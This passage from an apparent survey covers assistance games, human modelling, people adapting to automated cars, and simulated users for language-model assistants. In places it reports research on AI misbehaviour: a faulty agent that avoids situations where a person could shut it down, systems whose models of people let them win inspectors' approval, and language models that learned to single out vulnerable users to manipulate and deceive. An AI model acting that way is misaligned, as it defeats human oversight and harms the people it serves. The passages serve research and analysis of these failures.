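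*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a programming mistake can have the same effect. In its example, an agent chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. One time in ten, a sign error makes the agent value the risky option at 2 + 52θ. This is always more than 1, so the agent takes the risky option whatever the person says about θ. In one case in twenty, the agent is faulty and θ is 1, and the person loses 50 points. These losses lower the average score by 2.5 points, and no outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative whatever the person does.

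Adding a shutdown command doesn't help if the faulty agent is free to ignore it. Forcing the agent to obey the command raises the achievable average to 0.9, but a faulty agent will, if it can, avoid situations where the person could give the command. Carey argues that people need an off switch most when the designers have made a mistake, which is also when the theory's guarantee fails.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making an agent less certain about a person's goal than its evidence warrants reduces the value it produces, because the agent has trouble choosing which action to propose. The loss was greater when the agent had more actions to choose from.

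Even a correct agent may have reason not to ask if it knows something the person doesn't. In an example from Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, an agent has code for deleting some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the agent knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely:

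| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the person should agree only on version 2.0, and the average is 1 point. The best plan is to run 1.0 code without asking and to ask about 2.0 code, which averages 1.75. If the agent could tell the person which code it had, the person could make every decision and the average would be 2. But Garber and colleagues prove that giving the person more information, or letting the two exchange a limited message, sometimes means the agent asks less often under the best plan.

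### AssistanceZero's building task

For years, researchers solved only assistance games with a handful of possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a much larger one in a version of Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks. A person and an agent build a house together, but only the person sees the blueprint. The grid has 11 by 10 by 10 cells and there are ten block types, including air, which allows more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Both gain 1 point for each correct placement or removal of a block and lose 1 for each incorrect one.

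The researchers first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular model-free method. The agent learned to do almost nothing, because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong. The shared reward also rose and fell with the person's actions, so what the agent learned most clearly was not to build. After much tuning, it built 7 percent of the house. One adjustment was to reward the agent only for its own blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous elsewhere, because the agent might gain by stopping the person from doing the work.

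Their own method extends AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by self-play, and separates working out the goal from deciding what to do:

1. A neural network reads the history of the game. For every cell, it predicts which block the finished house will have there. It also predicts the person's next action.
2. The agent searches ahead by trying one of its own actions, drawing a human action from the prediction and working out the resulting state.
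3. It scores each imagined step by its average reward over the possible houses.
4. It repeats this many times, exploring promising actions further, and uses the network to estimate the value of the states where it stops.
5. It chooses mostly among the actions that it explored most often. Training then adjusts the network to match the search's choices, the actions that the modelled person took and the actual house.

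A simulated person working alone built 71 percent of the house. With the new agent's help, the total rose to 80 percent, and the agent built 27 percent itself. The person's block placements and removals fell from 200 to 158. The agent did just as well when it used the trained network without searching, so the advantage came from better training and not from extra computation during the game.

### Eight models of the builder

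An agent trained this way needs a simulated person to practise with. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight such models, all of which had access to the blueprint. They trained two to build well, one with PPO and one with AlphaZero. They trained three more by behaviour cloning on 18 recorded games by five people, with a skilled human helper in half of the games. One of these models learned from the games played alone, one from the games with a helper and one from both. The last three used piKL to combine each cloned model with planning towards the finished house.

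The table shows how four of them compared with real people when building alone. Lower prediction error, measured as cross-entropy, is better.

| Model of the person | Prediction error | House finished after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| behaviour cloning, all recordings | 1.89 | 41% |
| piKL, all recordings | 1.98 | 75% |
| real people | – | 80% |

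The researchers then trained an agent with each model and tested each agent with all eight models. Agents trained with the piKL models did best, and those trained with the PPO and AlphaZero models did worst.

The PPO model included some randomness to approximate the noisy-rational model, but it still didn't build like a person. After three minutes, it had finished 79 percent of the house, while real people had finished 25 percent. An agent that expects such a fast builder is likely to misread a slower one. If someone leaves a gap in a wall, the agent may conclude that the blueprint has a window there, when the person just hasn't filled it yet.

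But the result isn't evidence against modelling goals. The cloned models also knew the blueprint and predicted individual actions best, but their small errors accumulated and they built too slowly. The piKL models did well because they pursued the goal in roughly the way people do. A designer would be wrong to assume that knowing someone's goal is enough to predict how they will pursue it.

This ranking comes from tests with simulated people, six of whom were based on the same 18 games. Only the agent trained with the piKL model of all the recordings went on to play with real people.

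### The study with sixteen builders

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the AssistanceZero agent with one trained much as companies build language-model assistants. The second agent first learned from 10,000 simulated games to predict builders' actions without seeing the blueprint, and then learned to imitate the skilled human helper. In simulation, it built about 3 percent of the house, compared with 26 percent for the AssistanceZero agent.

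Sixteen people then each built one house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with each of the two agents, and with a human expert, in varying order. They didn't know who or what was helping them. They rated helpfulness on a five-point scale, giving the imitating agent 1.7, the AssistanceZero agent 3.1 and the human expert 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with the AssistanceZero agent than when they built alone.

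Participants were impressed by how the agent learned from corrections. When it built a wall too high and the person removed one block, it removed the rest of the row. Nobody had programmed this rule; the agent had learned to treat a removed block as evidence about the blueprint.

The study is good evidence that an agent can help real people while unsure of their goal, even when the number of possible goals is enormous. It is weaker evidence that assistance games are generally better than the usual training. The imitating agent had only nine games with a human helper to learn from, and the researchers didn't test a version trained further on people's ratings. The blueprint also gave every participant one fixed goal that the score measured exactly, which people at home seldom have.

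### Actions as signals

The AssistanceZero agent learned from a modelled person who didn't adapt their actions to inform it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) studies what happens when the person chooses actions partly as signals and the agent interprets them as signals.

In one example, two blocks are already stacked, and the person and the agent will each add one. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side. Shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The agent starts out 80 percent sure that the person wants B, but the person wants A and so puts a block at the side.

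An agent that takes the person's first move literally assumes that someone who wants A would always make it and someone who wants B would make it half the time. Its belief in A rises from 20 percent to only one third, so it puts its own block on top and completes B. The agent would also have completed B if the person had started with the top block, so the person can't get shape A whichever block they start with.

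Lazarski and Fernández Fisac add one round of reasoning about each other:

1. The agent imagines a person who builds as if alone.
2. It imagines a literal agent that interprets that person's actions and sometimes makes mistakes.
3. It imagines a person who knows how the literal agent would respond. If this person wants B, they put their block on top, which removes all doubt. If they want A, they put it at the side.
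4. It interprets the real person's action as if it came from the person in step 3.

A block at the side now means A, whatever the agent believed at first. The researchers prove that one round is enough to find the best policies whenever each goal has its own signal and signalling has no downside for the person. Computing these policies takes about as long as planning for a known goal.

The proof assumes that people choose their signals almost perfectly, and the researchers tested the method only in calculations. If people in the example don't think about signalling, those who want B put their block at the side half the time, and each time the new agent wrongly treats them as wanting A. With 80 percent of people wanting B, it places the wrong block in 40 percent of games, twice as often as the literal agent. The new agent does better only if more than half of the people who want B deliberately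 signal it.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge the concern that such agents depend more on assumptions about people, but argue that the agents also give people more control. This is true in the example, because anyone who learns the code can get either shape. The literal agent makes fewer mistakes with people who haven't learned the code, but it can never give anyone shape A.

### Learning to guess goals without labels

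Real homes have no blueprints that a network can learn from. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, train small language models to infer goals from recorded behaviour, without anyone labelling what the people in the recordings wanted. After each new action, the model lists several possible goals, such as setting the table for two, and gives each a probability qᵢ. Its training reward is

Σ qᵢ × [log P(actions | goalᵢ) + log P(goalᵢ)] − Σ qᵢ log qᵢ

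The first term inside the brackets is high when a goal makes the observed actions likely, as estimated by a planning program or another language model. The second term is high when the goal is plausible before any actions are observed. Without it, the model could explain nearly everything by guessing that the person wants every object in the house. The last sum rewards the model for spreading its probability over several goals. For any given list of goals, the total is highest when the probabilities follow Bayes' rule, so the model learns to produce in one step roughly the same answer as a slow calculation.

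In a simulated household, an agent using the trained model helped a simulated person finish tasks 19.1 percent faster. Removing parts of the method showed how much the agent depended on staying unsure:

| Version | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| full method | 19.1% |
| no check on whether goals are plausible | 17.0% |
| only one goal considered | 10.3% |
| no reward for spreading probability | 5.2% |

Zhang and colleagues also tested the agent with 12 people doing household tasks in the simulator. They were 19.7 percent faster with its help than alone, compared with 2.6 percent faster with the same language model without the training. Gemini 3 Flash, a general-purpose model from late 2025, made them 23.4 percent faster, which wasn't a statistically significant difference from MindZero. In a simpler grid world, Gemini 3 Flash gave no speed-up because its guesses changed so often that the agent kept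 turning round.

MindZero still needs assumptions about how people choose. These come from the program that estimates how likely an action is under each goal, and if its estimates are wrong about people, the trained model will be too. The method also leaves out what the person thinks about the agent, so it would miss the signals in the block example.

The person's goal may also be missing from the agent's list of possible goals. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026) use a language model to keep proposing new goals as a person steers a robot arm. Once the oven is open, for instance, putting food in it becomes a candidate. If the person's movements fit none of the candidates, the robot returns full control to the person. In a study with 12 people, participants spent less time steering and were more satisfied than with existing methods.

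### Keeping options open instead

An agent could also help without guessing the goal. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) propose that it should increase the person's empowerment, which measures how much their actions can affect what happens. In a simple world without chance, this is the logarithm of the number of different states they can reach in a given time. Opening doors so that someone can reach four rooms instead of one raises it from 0 to 2 bits. A door too small for them, or a second door to the same room, adds nothing.

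Du and colleagues tested this in a grid world where heavy blocks surrounded a simulated person. The agent could move the blocks but didn't know which square the person wanted to reach. These are the results of 100 trials for each agent:

| Agent | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| told the goal | 100% | 1.9 |
| infers it from two candidates, one correct | 100% | 2.6 |
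| infers it from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| infers it from all squares | 50% | 2.3 |
| increases empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

The agents that inferred goals failed when they put a block on the square the person wanted. The person waited beside it, which gave the agent no new evidence, and neither moved the block. The empowering agent was slower but never trapped anyone. Du and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, so that an agent that had blocked the goal square could clear it by switching to empowerment. They tested a rough version of the empowerment method with people playing Lunar Lander. The agent learned to steady the spacecraft without knowing where the landing pad was, and people landed successfully more often.

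Counting reachable states treats every state as equally useful, but people often want to give up options. Someone who locks the front door at night makes fewer places reachable, and an agent that only counted reachable places would prefer the door unlocked. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers et al., 2024) instead measures how much information a person's choices carry about what happens later. The measure is 1 bit if someone turns left or right equally often and each turn leads to a different room, and 0 if the agent carries them to the same room either way. The method did better than earlier ones in the grid world and also worked in Overcooked.

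Myers and colleagues prove that raising this measure guarantees the person a certain average reward over a long enough period, provided the person is noisily rational, can eventually reach every state and is equally likely to have any goal. The method is meant to avoid assumptions about goals, but the last condition is a strong one. It is reasonable when the agent knows nothing about what the person wants, but it wastes any good evidence the agent has.

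*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to writing code. The agent completes only the text that a language model can predict with high confidence, then stops so that the programmer makes the design decisions.

These methods usually consider one person at a time. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) adds a bystander and finds that the agent can take away the bystander's influence while helping the user. The bystander's actions led to many different outcomes when the agent was absent, but all led to the same one when it was present. On the narrow road, a van could keep all its passenger's routes open by staying in the middle, so that an oncoming driver could only wait. Designers who use these methods don't need to know anyone's goals, but they still have to decide whose options count.

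### The case for modelling people less

Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argue in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019) that modelling people brings risks of its own. They imagine an advanced AI system that designs public transport for a new city, with people inspecting its plans before construction. If the system knows nothing about people, a plan that impresses the inspectors is probably a good plan. If it has a detailed model of people, the plan may impress them because it suits what inspectors tend to approve, so their approval is weaker evidence that the plan is good.

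Kumar and Garrabrant want more research on systems that work without human models, alongside research on systems that use them. They accept that it is hard to specify a useful task without referring to what people want. Their argument is strongest for technical work, where a system can be useful without predicting anyone. It applies less well to an AI system driving a van on a narrow road, which has to predict the other driver somehow.

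Assistance games answer part of the objection. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that the agent's reward depends on what the person really wants, not on their approval, so the agent gains nothing by fooling them. This is true if the designers have specified the game correctly. If they have made a mistake like Carey's sign error, the agent's knowledge of people could make the mistake harder to notice.

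Designers can reduce this risk by giving each part of an agent only the information about people that it needs. A van's emergency braking system needs information about how fast pedestrians can move, but not about what would convince a safety inspector that the brakes work.

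## When people adjust to the agent

The recordings of regular drivers on the narrow road had been accurate, but those drivers stopped waiting once they noticed that the van always gave way. Any model of people that designers fit before launching an agent can become inaccurate in the same way, because people adjust to the agent after it launches.

### A forecast that changes the street

Suppose 10 percent of the people waiting at a busy kerb step out in front of an approaching car, and the makers of an automated car build this figure into its software. The more people the car expects to step out, the more often it slows and lets them cross. People notice and take more chances:

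share who step out = 10% + 0.8 × share the car expects

With a forecast of 10 percent, the actual share is therefore 18 percent. The makers refit the model to new recordings and relaunch the car with a forecast of 18 percent, and the share rises to 24.4 percent.

Each person who steps out delays the car by 10 seconds. A wrong forecast also costs time, because the car brakes hard for people it didn't expect or slows for people who would have waited. Let this second cost, in seconds, be the square of the error in percentage points, divided by 25. The cost per waiting pedestrian then changes like this:

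| Launch | Expected share | Actual share | Average cost to the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 18% | 4.36 s |
| 2 | 18% | 24.4% | 4.08 s |
| 3 | 24.4% | 29.5% | 4.00 s |
| 4 | 29.5% | 33.6% | 4.03 s |
| 10 | 44.6% | 45.7% | 4.62 s |
| after many more | 50% | 50% | 5.00 s |

The forecast gets more accurate with every refit and ends up exactly right. But the results are best at a forecast of 25 percent, when 30 percent of pedestrians actually step out. The makers came very close to that forecast on their third launch, then moved past it because at each refit they treated the latest share as a fixed fact about pedestrians.

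Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a general theory of such cycles. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Let θ stand for the model's settings, D(θ) for the behaviour that people show once the model is in use, and ℓ(z; θ) for the loss when a person does z. Refitting chooses

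θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average ℓ(z; θ) when z comes from D(θₜ)

A model is performatively stable if refitting returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest average loss on the behaviour it produces itself, with z drawn from D(θ) rather than D(θₜ). In the example, 50 percent is stable and 25 percent is optimal. As the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes, neither property implies the other in general.

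Perdomo and colleagues prove that refitting converges if the loss is smooth and curves upwards strongly enough, and if people's behaviour is not too sensitive to changes in the model. In the example, each refit removes a fifth of the remaining distance to 50 percent. If the share rose by more than one point for every point added to the car's forecast, refitting would push the forecast to 100 percent. Under similar conditions, stable and optimal models lie near each other, but Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that a stable model can still be far from optimal, and they develop methods that search for the optimum directly.

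To find the 25 percent setting, the makers would need to know the 0.8 in the formula, which they can't work out from recordings made under one setting. They could try different settings in different districts, or estimate people's response from a model of what pedestrians want. The theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same behaviour, but people who have spent a year among yielding cars might keep stepping out for a while after the cars start yielding less.

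"Optimal" here also means optimal for the car, and whether the cycle ends badly depends on whose time the designers count. Suppose stepping out saves each pedestrian 10 seconds of waiting, and the designers count that time equally with the car's. The time the pedestrian saves then cancels the car's delay, so only wrong forecasts count against a setting, and 50 percent becomes the best setting as well as the stable one.

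### Pedestrians and cars that always stop

In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, Millard-Ball (2018) treats crossing the road as a game of chicken, in which the driver and the pedestrian each want the other to give way but both lose if neither does. Drivers don't want to hit anyone, but a few are drunk or distracted, and the small risk of meeting one keeps most pedestrians on the kerb.

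Suppose crossing now saves a pedestrian 20 seconds, and they consider being hit as bad as losing 100 million seconds, or about three years. They should cross only if the chance of being hit is below one in five million. They would therefore wait for a human driver if the chance was one in 100,000, but cross in front of an automated car if it was one in 50 million. Their goal and attitude to risk are the same in both cases, so the difference in behavior comes from the car's policy.

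In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), a summary for city planners, Millard-Ball expects the safety of automated cars to slow them down in dense city centres. Cyclists could safely ride in front of them, and other automated cars could cut in, because the car behind would brake. A passage quoted by UC Santa Cruz compares the passenger's experience to driving through a street of "unaccompanied five-year-old children".

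Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes three kinds of city the game could lead to. Pedestrians might take over the centre, with cars dropping passengers at its edge. Governments might put up fences and fine people for crossing in the wrong place. Or people might keep driving themselves, because pedestrians are more likely to give way to a human driver, who might not stop.

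Millard-Ball told HERE, a mapping company, that the analysis is "certainly not a prediction". It assumes that pedestrians can tell which cars drive themselves, which is difficult while most cars still have human drivers, and that people respond sensibly to small risks. *Driver Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings Are Not in Line With the Nash Equilibrium* reports an experiment that linked a driving simulator to a pedestrian simulator. The 32 pairs of people who took part varied widely and did not follow the game's equilibrium.

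### Do people exploit cooperative machines?

A pedestrian might step out in front of an automated car simply because it is safer. But people might also be less considerate towards a machine than towards a person who behaves in the same way. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) tested this in nine online experiments, in which almost 2,000 people played for small sums of money. Each person played one game, once, with either an anonymous person or an AI agent that copied typical human choices.

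In the Trust game, the first player can end the game immediately, which gives both players 30 points. If the first player cooperates instead, the second player chooses between giving both players 70 points and taking 100 while the first player gets nothing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, both players choose at the same time, and each does better by defecting if the other cooperates. In Stag Hunt, a player who defects against a cooperative partner scores more than the partner but less than they would have by cooperating.

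The researchers also invented a game called Reciprocity. The second player can do the first a favour that brings no extra reward, and the first then decides whether to share the gains or keep everything. These are the shares of people who cooperated:

| Game | People in the experiment | With a person | With the AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 403 (both roles) | 74% | 78% |
| Trust, second player | as above | 75% | 34% |
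| Prisoner's Dilemma | 201 | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 204 | 69% | 56% |
| Stag Hunt | 205 | 86% | 80% |
| Reciprocity, final choice | 326 | 43% | 22% |

Second players in the Trust game were about as likely to expect cooperation from an AI agent (83 percent) as from a person (79 percent), but they took advantage of the agent's cooperation more often. The difference between playing an agent and playing a person was not significant in Stag Hunt, which suggests that people weren't mainly trying to beat the machine. In Reciprocity, people who kept everything felt much less guilty when the other player was an AI agent.

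The Trust result is very strong. The results for Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma are weaker: they are significant in one-sided tests but would narrowly miss the usual threshold in two-sided ones. In four further experiments with 636 people, the Trust result held up, but people cooperated more in Chicken than before. Karpus and colleagues attribute this partly to greater caution during the pandemic. Chicken is the game most like a road crossing, so this leaves an important gap in the evidence about self-driving cars.

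The effect also varies by country. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, repeated the Trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma with 600 people in Japan. They expected some exploitation there too, but participants cooperated with AI agents as much as with humans and reported similar feelings about exploiting either. A designer who measured people's response in only one of the countries could be wrong about the other.

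Taking points from a program that has no use for them may be reasonable, but an automated car often has a passenger, and someone who holds up the car also delays that passenger, perhaps without thinking of them. In one version of the 2021 experiments, the AI agent earned money for an institution, and people still exploited it in the Trust game. Karpus and colleagues did not test what happens when a particular person bears the loss.

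### Around robotaxis and delivery robots

Companies now run enough driverless taxis for researchers to look for these effects on real roads. In *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) used recordings from cars run by Waymo, a robotaxi company, to compare 706 occasions when a driver pulled in front of the Waymo with 3,172 when a driver pulled in front of a human-driven vehicle nearby. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of the Waymo and 9.57 metres in front of the human-driven vehicles. The difference remained when the researchers compared only vehicles travelling at similar speeds.

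Drivers may be exploiting a car they know will brake, or they may have correctly judged that a smaller gap is safe in front of it. Alhuraish and colleagues take the higher speed of the drivers who cut in on the Waymo as support for exploitation. But the median driver was going about 7 kilometres an hour faster than the Waymo, so the gap was already growing, which makes a short gap less dangerous. Gaps under 5 metres were also rarer in front of the Waymo, at 9.1 percent against 14.4 percent. The recordings don't show whether drivers became bolder as they got used to the cars.

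Robotaxi passengers in China have noticed similar behaviour. In *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), one passenger says that other cars dare to cut in because the robotaxi won't compete for a lane, and another says it brakes hard whenever a car cuts in.

There is less evidence about pedestrians. *Wait or cross?* (2026) summarises a survey in Australia in which 493 people said they would be more willing to make a risky crossing in front of an automated vehicle than a human-driven one, though they may act differently at a kerb. In one anecdote, from Futurism's *Lads Force Waymo to Play Football*, two sports influencers lined up in front of a Waymo as if for an American football play and tried to trick it into moving too early. The car stayed where it was until they gave up.

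Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested the game with a real vehicle. Twenty-seven people each crossed its path 20 times. For safety, it moved at only 0.2 metres a second, and a passenger could stop it. Pedestrians got through first in 57 percent of the contested moments. Their behaviour fitted a model in which a collision was only as bad as a 3-second delay, probably because they knew it could hardly hurt them. The passenger made three emergency stops, and each time the pedestrian said they had been testing the passenger on purpose. The experiment shows little about ordinary traffic, but it does show that some people soon test the limits of a safety guarantee.

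None of this amounts to the takeover of city streets in Millard-Ball's game, perhaps partly because the cars don't always yield. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) reports that a journalist recorded more than a dozen Waymos driving past while he tried to use a marked crossing in San Francisco. A year later, a Waymo manager said in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) that the company had been making its cars "confidently assertive" because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. Studies of pedestrians around Waymos therefore measure responses to a driving policy that keeps changing.

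Caution can also cause problems when no one is exploiting it. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 serious crashes between August 2025 and March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, six times while it was yielding. When a Waymo's own actions contributed to a crash, it had almost always been too cautious. Even so, Waymo estimates that its cars have 92 percent fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers in the same cities.

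People often yield to slower robots. Researchers who walked beside delivery robots on crowded streets in Seoul report that people consistently had to give way and that the robots rarely moved to avoid anyone (*Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, 2026). How people adapt to a machine seems to depend on what it does when they stand in front of it.

### Like a train, or always under revision

One way to deal with people's adaptation to an agent is to build an agent that never adapts. Azaria compares such an agent to a train. Trains can't stop suddenly, so people have learned to keep off the tracks or cross them carefully. The designers don't need a detailed model of people. They only need to assume that people have goals and will work out how to pursue them around a machine that always does the same thing.

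If a van always drove on when it met another car on the narrow road, regular drivers would learn to wait. The van would then earn 30 points per meeting and the other driver 20, with no crashes. But every driver who hadn't yet learned would risk a crash, in which both parties would lose 100 points. A visitor, a child or someone with poor eyesight might never learn in time. Azaria rejects the train as a model for cars because it moves the responsibility for avoiding a collision from the agent to the person. Railways reduce the danger with barriers and separate tracks. The fences in one of Millard-Ball's scenarios would do the same for cars, but they would leave pedestrians worse off.

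People also have to be able to tell what the agent will do. *Walking with Robots* (2026) reviews studies in which passers-by did the work of coordinating with robots by clearing a space for them or adjusting their own movements. It also describes how, when a self-driving car stops in traffic, other road users can't tell whether it is yielding to them or has stopped for some other reason. Even if the car follows a simple rule of always stopping when it is unsure, people can't predict when it will stop if they can't see what it is unsure about.

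Soni and Fox's vehicle compromised between always yielding and never yielding. Twice a second, when it was on course to meet a pedestrian, it chose at random between full speed and half speed. The chance of slowing increased as they got closer but never reached 100 percent, so a pedestrian could not count on the vehicle to give way. In theory, this lets the vehicle make progress with very few collisions. The pedestrian still bears nearly all the physical risk, while the passenger saves time. Soni and Fox suggest that the threat of coming uncomfortably close might be enough to make pedestrians yield, without any real risk of a collision.

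The other approach is to keep revising the model. Azaria describes two ways to do this: designers can run the agent among a new group of people and refit the model to those people's behavior, or they can keep updating a model that takes the agent's actions as an input. This puts more of the work on the designers, who have to keep collecting data. But the first people to meet each new version suffer the effects of its errors, usually without having agreed to take part in a test.

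Repeated refitting can also settle on a bad outcome, as the forecast at the kerb did. Azaria warns that the agent and people may both become selfish, and suggests combining refitting with a remedy, such as having the agent give weight to people's utility.

Some of the early rounds could take place in simulation instead. Wang and colleagues trained the pedestrian and driver in their model of the Leeds zebra crossing together, so that each adapted to the other. Wang's later thesis, *Modelling Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), used a human-like pedestrian model to test an automated vehicle's complete control software. Difficult encounters generated with the model helped tune the vehicle's braking, which made the simulated crossings safer and more efficient. Simulation can spare real people the risks of the first encounters, but simulated pedestrians will discover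 the tricks that real people would only if the designers have given them roughly the right goals and abilities.

### Planning to change what people do

An agent that can predict how people will adapt can use those predictions to steer them. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) say in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* that a robot influences someone when its actions change the person's behaviour in a way that raises the robot's own reward. For example, a car might edge into a lane so that the driver behind makes room. As the merge experiment showed, models fitted only to passive recordings can miss opportunities to influence people, but an agent that considers people's reactions when it plans will look for them.

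Most earlier methods assume that a person always reacts to the same action in the same way. Sagheb and colleagues found that these methods worked for the first few interactions and then lost their effect. A driver who has made room several times may start to speed up and close the gap. Their framework assumes that the robot can't see the person's current strategy directly and that this strategy changes in response to what the robot does. The robot estimates the strategy and how it is changing, then chooses actions based on how they will affect the current interaction and later ones.

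They tested this with 11 people who interacted with a drone and 20 who drove a simulated car beside an automated one. Over more than 25 interactions, the new method maintained its influence on people better than the earlier methods did. It solves one of the problems Azaria raises, because the robot no longer plans as if people's behavior were fixed. But it also removes a protection, because people can escape the influence of a robot with a fixed model by changing their habits, and this robot is designed to adapt to those changes.

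### Changing the preferences that judge the agent

So far, people have changed their actions while wanting the same things as before. An agent may also change what they want. Suppose a news app chooses between calm reporting, which a reader currently values at 6 points a month, and angry commentary, which the reader values at 4. After a month of angry commentary, the reader's tastes would shift, and they would value it at 9 and calm reporting at 3. Over a year, the two plans earn these totals:

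| Preferences used to score the year | Calm reporting | Angry commentary |
|---|---|---|
| those the reader has at the start | 72 | 48 |
| those the reader has each month | 72 | 103 |
| those the reader has at the end | 72 | 108 |

An app that learns from monthly ratings uses the middle row. If it plans a year ahead, it chooses angry commentary, even though the reader would have rejected that plan at the start. This can happen even if the app measures the reader's preferences perfectly every month. Scoring everything by the starting preferences would prevent it, but would also stop the app from helping someone develop a taste for opera that they would later be glad to have. Designers have to decide which preferences count, as they do with a person's impulsive and forward-looking sides.

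Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this problem in general. In their formalism, the person's utility function is part of the state of the world, so the agent's actions can change it. They show that methods which assume fixed preferences can reward an agent for influencing people in ways they may not want. A shorter planning horizon helps somewhat. The news app, for example, would choose calm reporting if it planned only one month ahead. They also compare eight definitions of what it means to serve someone whose preferences change. Each definition either permits undesirable influence or makes the agent too cautious to be very useful.

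The goal of predicting accurately can be enough to give an agent an incentive to change people, even if it has no long-term plan or commercial motive. A coin-tossing example from Perdomo and colleagues shows how. Suppose 70 percent of a group would say yes to something without a forecast, and each percentage point by which a forecast exceeds 50 percent raises that share by a fifth of a point. A forecast of 75 percent is exactly right, because it raises the share to 75 percent. But a forecast of 83 percent has a lower average squared error (0.183 against 0.188), even though only 77 percent then say yes. The higher forecast makes people's answers more alike and so easier to predict, which reduces the error by more than being wrong about the share adds to it.

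Feedback from users can reward influence more directly. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models to earn approval from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate and deceive users who rewarded it. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behaved appropriately with the rest, so an average over all users could easily miss the problem. Adding safety training or screening the data with another language model sometimes helped, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. Because the users were simulated, the experiment is better evidence about what this kind of training rewards than about how many real people would be vulnerable.

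## Language-model assistants and simulated users

Developers of language-model assistants also often train or test them with simulated users, played by another language model, because conversations with people are expensive to collect and impossible to repeat exactly. What the assistant learns about people then depends on how that model behaves.

### A goal that the assistant cannot see

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, set out the usual arrangement:

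1. Each conversation has a goal g, such as making a text more concise. The designers give g to the simulated user but not to the assistant.
2. The simulated user writes a message uₜ, based on g and the conversation so far.
3. The assistant replies with aₜ, based only on the conversation.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the simulated user ends the conversation or it reaches a limit, which was five exchanges in their experiments.
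5. A judge, here another language model, reads both the conversation and the goal and gives a score. Training then adjusts the assistant to raise its average score.

The assistant's reward is R(g, u₁, a₁, …, uₙ, aₙ), but its policy π(aₜ | u₁, a₁, …, uₜ) does not take g as an input. This resembles an assistance game, except that the reward is a judge's estimate rather than the person's own utility.

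A simulated user is a behaviour model that takes the user's goal as an input. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), groups such models with programs that predict how a web page or a computer terminal will respond to an agent. For the assistant, both serve the same purpose, because the user's replies also determine what happens after each action it takes.

τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, uses a fixed rule instead of a judge. The agent works for an airline or a shop and must follow company policy. The simulated customer gets written instructions, for example to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. At the end, the rule compares the company's database with the expected result and gives 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.

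*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that the τ-bench customer ends the conversation only when it has achieved its goal. It can't decide that the flight costs too much and leave. In a comparison with real purchase records, the simulation was least accurate for the customers who didn't buy.

### The same tasks with 451 people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks. They compared these people with 31 simulators on the same tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout.

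In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name, a postcode and, if possible, the order number, the person playing the customer typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, explained that it couldn't remember the order number, and thanked the agent at the end. It finished in three turns, while the person needed eight. Overall, 29 percent of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1 percent of GPT-4o's, and about 15 percent contained a polite expression, compared with 49 percent of GPT-4o's.

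For each feature like these, Zhou and colleagues calculate

likeness = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) ÷ (M + H)

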